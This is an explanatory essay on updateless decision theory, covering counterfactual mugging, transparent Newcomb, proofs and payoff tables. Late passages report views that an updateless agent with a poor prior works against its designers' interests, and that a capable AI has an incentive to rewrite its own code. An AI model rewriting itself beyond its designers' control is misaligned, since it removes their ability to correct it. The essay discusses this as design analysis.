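# Building an agent to carry out the policy its creator would have chosen

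## Choosing a policy before the agent acts

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It usually considers one agent in one situation, with some information and a few possible actions. But an agent's creator (a programmer, an earlier version of the agent, or another agent) can choose a policy before the agent has seen anything. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might meet.

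The policy that looks best beforehand sometimes includes actions that look bad when the time comes to take them. A creator who wants the agent to carry out such a policy anyway could write it out and have the agent look up each action, or could give the agent a computation that works out which policy the creator would have chosen, given the creator's beliefs and goals, and have the agent obey the answer. Replacing the written-out policy with such a computation is called "policy substitution" here, since the literature has no settled name for it. The result is an updateless agent, which follows the policy that was best by its initial beliefs even when its later observations favour another action.

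### Observations, policies and priors

An observation here is all the information the agent has when it acts, including both its current input and its memories. An action is anything it can do in response. A policy assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every observation the agent might make. With n possible observations and m possible actions, there are mⁿ deterministic policies, so two observations and two actions give four.

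Comparing policies takes a set of probabilities and a measure of value. The prior is the set of probabilities that the creator gives to the possible states of the world before the agent observes anything. A utility function gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a policy π is then the average of those numbers, weighted by the prior:

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

The sum runs over the possible states w, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens to an agent with policy π in w. The policy with the highest V is the ex ante (Latin for "beforehand") optimal policy.

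Usually the agent doesn't need to consider whole policies. It can wait for its observation, update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and take the action with the highest expected utility. This works whenever the payoff in each state depends only on how the agent responds to the observation it gets in that state. The sum above then splits into one part for each observation, and the choice of action for an observation affects only that observation's part. The agent can therefore maximise the whole sum by maximising each part separately, which is equivalent to updating on each observation and then choosing the best action.

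*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) gives an example in which balls are drawn one at a time from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Dai's algorithm looks for the rule from past draws to predictions that has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out, and it never updates a belief. The best rule is to divide the number of red balls left by the number of balls left, which gives 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated after every draw would state the same probabilities.

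The shortcut fails when the payoff in one state depends on what the agent would have done in another. This dependence comes from a predictor, which in decision theory is any part of the environment that responds to what the agent would do, and not only to what it does. Decision theorists call problems that contain a predictor "Newcomblike", after Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in *Updateless decision theories*, writing that in normal problems, choosing a policy and updating before choosing an action give identical behaviour, while in some Newcomblike problems they may not.

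Two theories dominate the academic literature. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the option whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the option with the highest expected utility conditional on its being chosen, so an action can count as good because it is a sign of good things. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates CDT with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent treats the probability p that its copy cooperates as unaffected by its own choice. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. An EDT agent reasons that its copy will make the same choice it does, so it expects 2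 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

In their standard forms, CDT and EDT both have the agent update on its observations before it chooses. Updateless decision theory (UDT), the family of theories that began with Dai's post, instead has the agent choose a policy using its prior. *Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that whether to update is a separate question from whether to follow CDT or EDT. An agent can score whole policies by their causal effects or by what they are evidence for, and either way it does what it would have committed to do in advance.

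### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example of the best policy differing from the best action. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The predictor is honest and can tell what the agent would have done. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, and it will never meet the predictor again.

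Only the response to heads matters, so there are two policies to compare. If utility is simply money, they come out as follows.

| Policy | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Expected value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The expected value of a policy of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. Suppose the coin has landed heads. Once the agent updates on this, it ignores the tails outcome and compares losing $100 with losing nothing. An agent using CDT refuses to pay, since paying cannot cause the coin to have landed otherwise. An agent using EDT normally refuses too, because given heads, paying leaves it $100 poorer and is good news only about what would have happened on tails. (An agent that thinks it may itself be the simulation inside the predictor is an exception, because its answer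 could then still bring in the $10,000.) The trouble therefore comes from updating before choosing, rather than from how either theory connects actions to results.

Nesov set the conditions to rule out easier reasons to pay. If the game were repeated, paying would be an ordinary investment. One reader of the post offered a more everyday version, in which a friend spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize, picks the losing one, and asks you for the money back. Most people would pay, but other readers noted that paying would also protect the friendship, and there is no such relationship to protect with the predictor.

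Paying is the better policy even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, because the prize is a hundred times the payment. Suppose the predictor is right with probability q whichever policy the agent has. Paying is then worth 5,000q − 50 beforehand and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better when q is above 0.505.

The answer is more sensitive to the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a predictor, "No-mega", that gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay and nothing to the others. Suppose the prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting the original predictor. The policy of paying is then worth $4,950(1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so refusing is better once p exceeds about 0.33. Paying is therefore the best policy only if the prior makes games like Nesov's likely enough compared with games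 that reward refusing.

Once the prior is settled, there is little disagreement about what to do in advance. In Nesov's example, an agent that knew the game was coming could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it failed to hand over the $100. It would then pay if the coin landed heads. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize alone. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it uncontroversial that an agent that can commit itself, before the prediction, to leaving the smaller prize should do so. But he adds that the later self would then be carrying out a plan rather than making a decision. In counterfactual mugging, the agent never gets the chance to commit itself in advance, and whether it still has reason to pay is disputed.

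Unlike the agent, the creator chooses before the coin lands, or at least without knowing how it landed, so both columns of the table still count. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by examining the finished agent. Then a creator who builds an agent that pays on heads can expect $4,950, while one who builds an agent that updates on the coin and picks the best remaining action can expect nothing, even if the two agents have the same goals and the same prior. The creator is choosing a policy for the agent, but the agent, once it sees heads, seems to be choosing only whether to pay $100.

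### Where the idea comes from

Dai's 2009 post starts with a decision algorithm, S, that has access to its own source code. S receives an input X, a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it, so the consequences of Y are how that program would run if S returned Y on input X. If S returned a different output, anything else in the world whose behaviour depends logically on S would change too, including a predictor's model of S. The algorithm has a list of programs that the world might be and a utility function over how they run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

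Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a program of this kind. The agent starts with $100. An algorithm that hands over the money on heads ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, which is $4,950 more than the $100 it would end with if it always refused. When the algorithm receives the input "heads", it does not set the probability of tails to zero, because it may ignore a possible world only if nothing there depends on its answer, and the tails world contains a forecast of that answer. Dai acknowledged two gaps in the design. It relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to judge what follows from each output, in place of a theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about the result of a computation that has not been run), and it assumes that someone can translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

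The 2009 algorithm chose an output only for the input it had received. Dai later found a case where this goes wrong. Someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each of them $10 if one picks A and the other picks B. A copy that considers only its own input has no reason to prefer A to B, so both may pick A and get nothing. The revised UDT selects a full policy, which here means one of the four possible mappings from numbers to letters. Both copies run the same search and arrive at the same mapping (1 gives A and 2 gives B, for instance), and each picks the letter assigned to its number.

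In their work on designing reliable AI systems, Soares and Fallenstein also argue for choosing a policy before acting, based on what designers would prefer to build. Their main example is a blackmailer that targets only agents it expects to pay. Under CDT, the best choice is to pay once the demand arrives, but the best agent to build beforehand for that situation is one that refuses. They propose removing this mismatch by having the agent first choose the best policy, then use its observation to find the action that policy prescribes.

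Soares and Fallenstein claim that policy selection outperforms conditioning on observations wherever the two methods differ. An updating agent's choices, taken together, form a policy. A policy-selecting agent considers that policy along with the others, so the best one it finds cannot be worse. This argument is sound, but it judges policies by their expected value under the prior. In counterfactual mugging, after the coin lands heads, the agent that updated is $100 richer, and the argument gives no reason to prefer policy selection if only the remaining prospects count. The prior is the relevant standard for a creator, who has to choose before the coin lands. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for deciding by global policy, and they mention a procedure similar to Dai's that Meacham put forward in 2010.

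In the comments under his post, Dai suggested that an agent follow the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". He imagined two people who each design an AI and collect whatever it earns. The AIs face several problems with predictors and then play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other, with their code hidden. Dai expected both designers to want defection in that last game, but he disliked the idea of adding an exception to the decision algorithm to get it. Under his rule, the algorithm takes an input X, works out what its creator would have entered for X in a giant lookup table, given enough time and computing power, and returns that entry. One reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory, and Dai said he was exploring the implications and did not claim it was good AI design.

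Nobody could write such a table out. It needs an entry for every possible observation, and there are about 10³⁰ of those even if each observation is only 100 bits long. The creator therefore needs a way to get the best policy carried out without listing it.

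## How the creator's choice of policy is placed inside the agent

Dai's rule, "do what my creator would want me to do", suggests that the creator need not write out the table. The creator can instead store a prior, a utility function and a model of the problem in the agent, and have the agent search for the best policy. Dai offered no proof that this works, and others have made the point informally. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, remark that an agent that acts as it would ideally have committed itself to act gets the same results as one that really made the commitment. The definitions and proof here reconstruct that reasoning and state its assumptions about the problem.

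### The construction and its proof

A program p takes an observation and returns an action. Let [p] be the policy of p, so that [p](o) is what p does on observation o. Different programs can have the same policy, just as different programs can sort a list into the same order. Let U(p) be the payoff that the creator expects from running p, and let V(π) again be the value of policy π by the creator's prior and utility function. The problem is policy-determined if every program p satisfies

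U(p) = V([p])

A program's expected payoff then depends only on what it would do in each situation, not on its length or how it reaches its answers.

Let π* be a policy with the highest value. A lookup-table agent, t, stores π* and looks up each action in it. An embedded optimiser, q, works out π* and then looks up each action in the same way.

```
def t(o):
    return TABLE[o]                  # one stored entry per observation

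def V(policy):
    return sum(PRIOR[w] * UTILITY(w, policy) for w in STATES)

def q(o):
    best = None
    for policy in ALL_POLICIES:      # always in the same order
        if best is None or V(policy) > V(best):
            best = policy
    return best[o]
```

On every observation, q returns the action that π* assigns to it, so [q] = π*. Therefore U(q) = V([q]) = V(π*), which is also what t earns. No policy has a higher value than π*, so for any other program p, U(p) = V([p]) ≤ V(π*) = U(q).

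The proof shows that q earns as much as the table and that no program earns more than q. The first result requires only that all programs with the policy π* earn the same, whatever programs with other policies earn. The second requires payoffs to depend only on policy for all programs, not just those with π*. Suppose the creator values policies by testing lookup tables, and the best table earns 10 while another earns 5. If q also earns 10, the creator has lost nothing by leaving out the table. But an odd program with the same policy as the table that earns 5 could still earn 12, because something in the environment rewards its code. The creator would then have done better to write the odd program.

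Some formal definitions of a decision problem exclude such cases from the start. Abram Demski, in *Coherent Care*, treats a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a utility and a record of what happened. The function can call the procedure any number of times, including on hypothetical situations, but it cannot read the procedure's source code, so two procedures that always give the same outputs must get the same expected utility. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, get the same effect by making the policy the input. Their environments contain "dependants", such as predictors or twins, whose policies are functions of the agent's. In one example, Newcomb's predictor is right 75% of the time, so the policy of taking only the opaque box is worth $750,000 and the policy of taking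 both is worth $251,000.

V never refers to q, so the search in q isn't circular, even though the value of a policy can depend on a prediction of q and q has not yet chosen a policy. For each candidate policy, the model inside q computes what a predictor would do when facing an agent with that policy, and this requires only the candidate. A predictor can still forecast q by running it, since the run ends and returns an action. If the creator had instead written a model in which the predictor calls q, then q would call V, V would call q, and the program would never finish.

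Demski points out a drawback of this design. By his definition, a decision problem does not supply a prior, so an updateless procedure must include its own. No single updateless procedure is therefore best for every problem, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs and options (plus causal information, for CDT). With policy substitution, the creator writes the prior into q, so q is best by its creator's beliefs, but perhaps not by anyone else's.

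The step [q] = π* also assumes that the hardware runs the program correctly. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation can flip bits and make the robot misbehave. A long search may give radiation more chances to do this than a single lookup would. q and t would then carry out different policies, even though in theory they carry out the same one.

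### Random policies and ties

The best policy can be a random one. Cooper and colleagues describe identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank and now face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora wakes twice to make her choice, with no memory of the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. In one version, if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each waking with probability

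F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

With the payoffs in the example, Dorothea's expected utility is 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p). This is about 2.08 whether she always defects or always cooperates, but it reaches about 2.19 if she cooperates with probability 0.88. The proof also holds for random policies. A table can store the number 0.88, and q can compute it, as long as each then draws its action at random with that probability.

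A best policy always exists if there are finitely many observations and actions and the creator considers only deterministic policies, but it may not exist if random policies are allowed. Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the opaque box exactly when the agent's probability r of taking only that box is above one half. For such r, the agent's expected payoff is $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − r), which approaches $1,000,500 as r falls towards one half. No policy reaches that figure, because the box is empty when r is exactly one half, so any policy with r above one half can be improved by lowering r slightly. Here q has to select a policy that is close enough to the limit.

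There can also be several best policies. Dai's two numbered copies have two best policies, since it doesn't matter which copy picks A as long as the other picks B. If each copy broke the tie at random, they might follow different policies and pick the same letter. The pseudocode prevents this by going through the policies in a fixed order and keeping the first of the best ones. The search doesn't use the observation o, which appears only in the last line, so every run of q finds the same policy.

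### Transparent Newcomb

Unlike in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent in transparent Newcomb can see whether the large box contains $1,000,000, so its policy can depend on what it sees. The small box holds $1,000. A predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent then looks at both boxes and takes either the large one or both.

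With two possible observations (the large box is full or empty) and two possible actions, there are four deterministic policies. The table gives the value of each for a perfect predictor and for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Perfect predictor | Predictor wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | Take only the large box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
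| Take only the large box | Take both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take only the large box | $0 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $11,000 |

With a perfect predictor, the top two policies tie, so q can select either. They differ only in what the agent does when it sees that the large box is empty, which never happens under either policy. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the agent sometimes does find the large box empty, and taking the $1,000 in those cases adds 0.01 × $1,000, or $10, to the value of the policy. The best policy is then to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. It remains the best as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

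An agent that updates on what it sees does much worse. It takes both boxes whether the large box is full, to get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, or empty, to get $1,000 instead of nothing. This is the policy in the bottom row, so the agent nearly always finds the large box empty. MacDermott and colleagues give the same figures for the 1% case, with $11,000 for agents that use CDT or EDT and $990,010 for agents that have bound themselves in advance to leave the small box when the large one is full.

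The program q gets the larger sum without binding itself to anything. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running q on the observation "full". q computes the four values, picks the best policy and returns "take only the large box", so the predictor puts the million in. When the agent then sees a full box, q runs again, repeats the search and gives the same answer, even though the agent could now take an extra $1,000 without risking the million.

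These results depend on how the predictor decides whether to fill the large box, and authors use different rules. In Demski's version, the agent finds the large box empty. He argues that the best policy is to leave the small box even then, because agents with that policy find the large box full. One reader objected that the predictor should consider only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so an agent that sees an empty one is free to take both. The rule can change which policy is best. If the predictor considered only the agent's response to an empty box, the best policy would be to leave the small box when the large one is empty and take both when it is full, and the agent would get $1,001,000.

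Some authors have the predictor fill the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, without specifying what the agent sees. MacDermott and colleagues explain that this fails if the agent's policy is to take only the large box exactly when it is empty. Whatever the predictor does, this agent proves it wrong, so the predictor cannot be reliable as the problem requires. If the agent instead takes only the large box exactly when it is full, both possible predictions would come true, and the rule doesn't determine which one the predictor makes. V has no definite value in either case. The philosopher Christopher Meacham barred agents from having policies that falsify the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make predictions depend on the agent's policy, as a forecast of its response to one particular observation does. Every policy then has a value, so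 q has something to maximise.

### When the construction changes nothing

The shortcut of updating and then picking the best action gives the same result as q when the payoff in each state depends only on the response to the observation made there, and the policy has no influence on what that observation is. V is then a sum over observations:

V(π) = Σ P(o) × E[utility | o, π(o)]

Here P(o) is the prior probability of observing o, and the last factor is the expected utility of the action π(o) once the agent has updated on o. P(o) is the same for every action, so the best policy takes, for each observation, the action with the highest expected utility after updating. (If P(o) is zero, any action will do.)

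Suppose the creator gives rain a probability of 0.3 and has a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1 and getting wet has a utility of −5. If the forecast is rain, carrying the umbrella contributes −0.38 to V and leaving it contributes −1.2. If the forecast is dry, the contributions are −0.62 and −0.3. The best policy is therefore to follow the forecast, for a total of −0.68. An updating agent reaches the same policy by updating on the forecast before it chooses. It gives rain a probability of 63% after a forecast of rain and about 10% after a dry one, so it carries the umbrella only in the first case.

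For updating to be safe, V must split into one term per observation, and each term must contain only payoffs from states in which the agent makes that observation. Counterfactual mugging meets only the first condition. V depends on a single response, the one to the demand for $100, so it splits trivially. The term for that response is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, but the $10,000 comes from a state in which the agent never receives the demand. An agent that updates on the demand drops the $10,000 from the term and refuses to pay.

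In transparent Newcomb, a policy's value can't be split into a sum of separate terms, one for each observation. If it could, changing the response to an empty box would have the same effect on the value whatever the agent did on seeing a full one. But with a perfect predictor, taking both boxes when the large one is empty adds $1,000 to the value of a policy that also takes both when it is full, and nothing to the value of a policy that takes only the large box when it is full.

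Textbook decision theory mostly deals with problems that split in the required way. According to *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, the ordinary procedure of updating and then maximising applies, strictly speaking, only to games with one player who has one opportunity to act. In such games, an ordinary Bayesian agent gives the creator everything q would, with less computation.

### Choosing a rule and ignoring the observation

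Unlike ordinary decision-making, the loop in q compares whole policies instead of actions, and it does not use the observation while comparing them. MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to show that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have committed to act.

A causal graph represents each variable as a node and each direct causal influence as an arrow. For transparent Newcomb, the variables are the prediction P, the decision D and the payoff. Arrows run from P to D, since the agent sees the result of the prediction, and from both P and D to the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a node for each variable's rule, which determines how that variable responds to its causes. For D, this node is the agent's decision rule, R, which here is its policy. More arrows lead from R through the predictor's rule to P, because the predictor responds to what the agent would do.

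Under CDT, an agent that sees a full box computes, for each action d,

E[payoff | do(D = d), box full]

The expression do(D = d) means setting D to d from outside, without altering anything that comes before it in the graph. EDT conditions on D = d instead, as on any other piece of evidence. But the agent has already conditioned on the box being full, so neither calculation leaves room for the choice to affect the prediction, or to be evidence about it. Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead either way. An updateless version of CDT computes, for each rule r,

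E[payoff | do(R = r)]

Setting R affects both the decision and the prediction. The formula does not assume that the box is full, so the effect on the prediction counts.

An agent that compared rules but still conditioned on seeing a full box would value rules that take both boxes at $1,001,000 and the others at $1,000,000, so it would take both, as before. MacDermott and colleagues think it is somewhat difficult even to construct a reasonable problem in which comparing rules after conditioning differs from choosing an action in the ordinary way. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

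An agent that ignores the observation but still chooses a single action fails in another way, because it takes the same action whatever it observes. In the umbrella example, it would always carry the umbrella, for a loss of 1, while following the forecast would give an average loss of only 0.68.

Experiments can also illustrate the change from D to R. MacDermott and colleagues explain that one could find out which action CDT recommends by randomly assigning actions to many similar agents facing the problem and recording their payoffs. The assignment has to come from outside, so that the predictor cannot foresee it. For the updateless version, one would randomly assign decision rules instead. In transparent Newcomb with a 1% error rate, agents in the first experiment would do $1,000 better by taking both boxes. In the second, where the predictor responds to the rule, agents with the best rule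 would average $990,010, while those that always take both boxes would average $11,000. The second experiment is more informative for a creator, who decides which rule the agent will have before the predictor examines it.

A decision theory must also specify how choices relate to results. Besides the evidential and causal answers, MacDermott and colleagues consider the answer from functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed. As MacDermott and colleagues read it, an FDT agent considers what would follow if its decision rule were different wherever an instance of that rule exists. They call this logical causation, rather than physical causation. They combine each of the three answers with either updating or not updating, which gives six theories, and compare these theories on three problems.

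| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In transparent Newcomb, the agent takes both boxes when the large one is full under all three theories that update, and takes only the large one under all three that don't. The twin problem has no observations to ignore, so updating makes no difference there. Under updateless CDT the agent still defects, because changing its own rule has no physical effect on its twin's. A creator who installs q therefore also has to choose how q connects policies to results when it computes V, because that choice can change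 how V ranks policies.

MacDermott and colleagues note a problem with logical causation: nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would discover the effects of a logical intervention by observation or experiment. Updateless EDT needs only ordinary correlations between decision rules and payoffs. They suggest that it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that may not be well defined.

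### What the creator already knows

The proof takes the creator's prior as given, but Cole Wyeth argues in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* that designers of updateless agents are likely to install a bad prior. In the standard picture, the agent has something like the Solomonoff prior, which spreads probability over all computable worlds and favours simpler ones. An updateless agent with this prior will make sacrifices for worlds its designers already know are not real. Wyeth calls these sacrifices a tax, and regards an agent that makes them as misaligned with its designers. He wants agents to keep updating at least until they know more than their designers.

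His own example is a coin toss. On tails, a perfect predictor offers the agent $10. On heads, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have turned down the $10. Before the toss, the policy of turning down the $10 is worth $500 and the policy of taking it is worth $5. But suppose the designers already know the coin landed tails. If the agent's prior still gives heads a probability of one half, it will refuse the $10, costing the designers that money.

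This objection concerns the choice of V and doesn't affect the proof. In policy substitution, q is supposed to use the beliefs the creator holds when building the agent. A creator who knows that the coin landed tails gives heads a probability of zero, so the V stored in q favours taking the $10. If the creator stores a prior that reflects less than they know, q finds the best policy for a creator with that prior, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the payoff the actual creator expects. Wyeth similarly suggests that people thinking of adopting UDT themselves use a fairly recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know at that moment.

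Updatelessness also does not stop q from learning in the ordinary sense, because its policy can respond to observations. Where the problem splits in the way described earlier, q acts just as it would if it had updated. Wyeth thinks that the real world contains essentially no Newcomblike problems and that EDT is an excellent approximation in practice. If he is right, an updateless agent with a sensible prior will rarely act differently from an updating one, so the creator would gain or lose little by building the agent this way.

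The usual argument for making an agent updateless from the start is that an updating agent that foresees a counterfactual mugging has a reason to rewrite itself before the game begins. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this incentive as inherently risky in an AI system. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their own properties over time, which it calls "tiling", and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT. The proof above gives a simple reason to expect q to be stable in a policy-determined problem. Any successor r that q might build would earn V([r]), which cannot be more than V(π*) under q's own prior.

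Wyeth accepts that capable agents would choose to stop updating for future decisions, but he sees no strong reason for them to undo updates they have already made. He thinks designers should delay when an agent locks in its policy. They could deny it the ability to modify itself until it is roughly as intelligent as its designers, or design it so that it doesn't initially want to, for instance by having it trust only its designers to change its code.

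No creator can state all their knowledge as a probability distribution, just as none can fill in the lookup table by hand. A creator might therefore let the agent update on a large body of evidence first, and then fix the resulting probabilities as the prior for q. Evidence that arrives before the prior is fixed would change which policy counts as best, while anything the agent observes afterwards would only determine which entry of that policy it follows.

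## The requirement that payoffs depend only on the policy

The proof that q does at least as well as any other program depends on the equation U(p) = V([p]). This equation holds in Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging because both are designed so that the predictor responds only to what the agent would do. Real environments can also respond to a program's code, its running time or the heat it gives off. A creator therefore needs to know when the equation fails and how much q loses when it does.

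### From decisions to policies

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) introduces the requirement with an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option. This agent does well only on problems designed to suit it. Yudkowsky calls a problem "decision-determined" if everyone who makes the same decision gets the same payoff. If the problems that suit the alphabetical agent are decision-determined, an agent that maximises expected utility can do equally well on them, provided it can work out that the first option is best. Later writers usually speak of a "fair" problem class, in which payoffs can depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on its algorithm.

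For Yudkowsky, a problem is decision-determined if the steps that produce each agent's payoff depend only on chance and the kind of decision the agent makes, and on nothing else about the agent, such as its algorithm, name or genes. In Newcomb's problem, the decision matters both when the predictor fills the box and when the agent chooses. The problem is still decision-determined if the predictor is right only 90% of the time, because agents who make the same decision still have the same expected payoff.

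Past payoffs are not enough to establish that payoffs depend only on the policy. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines, A and B. Everyone who took A was ill for a week, and the few who took B were ill for a month, so A looks better for everybody. But suppose B makes people with one gene ill for a month and people with another gene ill for only a day, and everyone who has tried B so far had the first gene. The payoffs then depend on genes as well as decisions, although the past results don't show it. Similarly, a creator might test a handful of programs and find that those with the same policy always earned the same payoff, but an untried program with that policy might earn a different one.

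Yudkowsky then describes an agent, Gloria, who knows how decisions lead to payoffs and makes the decision with the highest expected payoff. No other agent can systematically outperform her on decision-determined problems. He claims only that someone could build Gloria, not that her performance makes her rational. The program q does for policies what Gloria does for decisions.

Yudkowsky's class is narrower than the class of policy-determined problems, because its payoffs can depend only on decisions the agent is certain to face. In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands tails, the payment depends on how the agent would have answered a demand it never receives. In transparent Newcomb, an agent may find the large box empty because of what it would have done if the box had been full. Both problems are policy-determined, since a policy includes a response to every possible observation, including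 those the agent never makes. Read strictly, Yudkowsky's definition excludes them, though he argues in the same paper that any agent able to modify itself beforehand would choose to leave the small box in transparent Newcomb.

The wider class also needs a different agent. The discussion of *Naive Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of aliens who practise extortion. An agent using timeless decision theory (TDT), the theory in Yudkowsky's paper, overlooks the scenario in which the aliens never appear, so it misses that refusing to pay makes extortion unlikely. It fails counterfactual mugging for the same reason. A UDT agent can consider both scenarios.

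Allowing random policies widens the class further. When the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in 1969, he said in a footnote that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. Yudkowsky concludes that Nozick's version is not decision-determined, because an agent that takes one box after a coin flip does worse than one that reaches the same choice by reasoning. But if a policy can assign probabilities to actions, flipping a coin is a different policy from taking one box for certain. Nozick's predictor responds to that difference, so his version can still be policy-determined.

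| What payoffs can depend on | Example | Agent that does best |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent has taken | Carrying an umbrella | A CDT agent |
| Decisions the agent faces, including forecasts of them | Newcomb's problem | Gloria |
| The whole policy | Counterfactual mugging | q |
| The program | Heating Up game (below) | Depends on the problem |

### Rewards for particular source code

Suppose someone pays a dollar to any agent whose source code, read as a binary number, is prime. Two programs with the same policy can then earn different amounts. The agent's actions can't affect whether it gets the dollar, but its creator can change the source code. A program of 1,000 characters is a number of about 8,000 bits, and roughly one in 5,500 numbers of that size is prime. By changing a comment at the end of q, the creator should find a prime version after a few thousand attempts. The comment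 doesn't affect how q behaves, so the creator gets the dollar without giving up policy substitution.

The equation fails here, but one version of q still does as well as any other program. A reward harms q only if it depends on a feature that no version of q can have. For example, if someone pays $10 to agents whose code contains no search, the lookup table gets the money and q cannot. An opponent who reads the code might also treat q and the lookup table differently.

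U is the payoff the creator expects, so the equation can hold even if the environment responds to the agent's code. Suppose the creator knows that a predictor will pay $10 either to agents that search or to agents that don't, and considers the two equally likely. Each kind of agent then has an expected gain of $5, so the problem is still policy-determined under the creator's prior. The problem would fail Yudkowsky's test, because the steps that produce the payoff refer to the agent's algorithm. Ignorance is less likely to preserve the equation when running time or heat affects the payoff, because the creator usually knows that they lower the payoff of the agent that computes more.

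### Running time and heat

As Yudkowsky points out, payoffs in a decision-determined problem cannot depend on when the agent reaches its decision, so a penalty for running time breaks the requirement. In the earlier umbrella example, following the forecast has an expected utility of −0.68, and always carrying the umbrella has −1. Suppose that looking up an action carries no penalty but searching for the best policy lowers utility by c.

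| Program | Expected utility | If c = 0.1 | If c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table that follows the forecast | −0.68 | −0.68 | −0.68 |
| q, which searches and then follows the forecast | −0.68 − c | −0.78 | −1.08 |
| One-line program that always carries the umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The lookup table beats q by exactly c. If c is above 0.32, even the one-line program beats q, despite having a worse policy.

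The creator also had to search for the best policy to write the table. The comparison leaves out this search because it happened before the agent started running. If the creator's computation counts as much as the agent's, the table and q require the same amount of computation for a single decision. The table requires less from the second decision onwards, unless q saves its result.

Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* describes the Heating Up game, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes and can take one. It can also take all ten if it cracks the box open, but this requires reversing a hash, which means finding an input that gives a known output from a function designed to make the search very hard. The box has a thermometer inside and destroys all the prizes if the agent's thinking gives off too much heat.

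Suppose the creator has already reversed the hash on another computer and stored the answer in a lookup table. An agent with this table opens the box without heating up and gets ten prizes. A program that works out the same answer during the game has the same policy, but it overheats and gets nothing, so it would have done better to take a single prize.

Soares used the game to criticise AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that learns to predict its environment and plans the actions it expects to earn the most reward. AIXI does not represent itself as running on hardware, so it cannot consider that thinking for longer might heat that hardware up. Wyeth doesn't think the example is very good. He argues that a practical approximation of AIXI that controls which computations it runs would learn from experience which ones produce heat. If it lacks that control, the problem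 is in a sense unfair, though the agent could still learn to predict the heat. The result therefore depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent. However, learning requires experience of similar situations, and an agent that overheats in its first game still loses the prizes.

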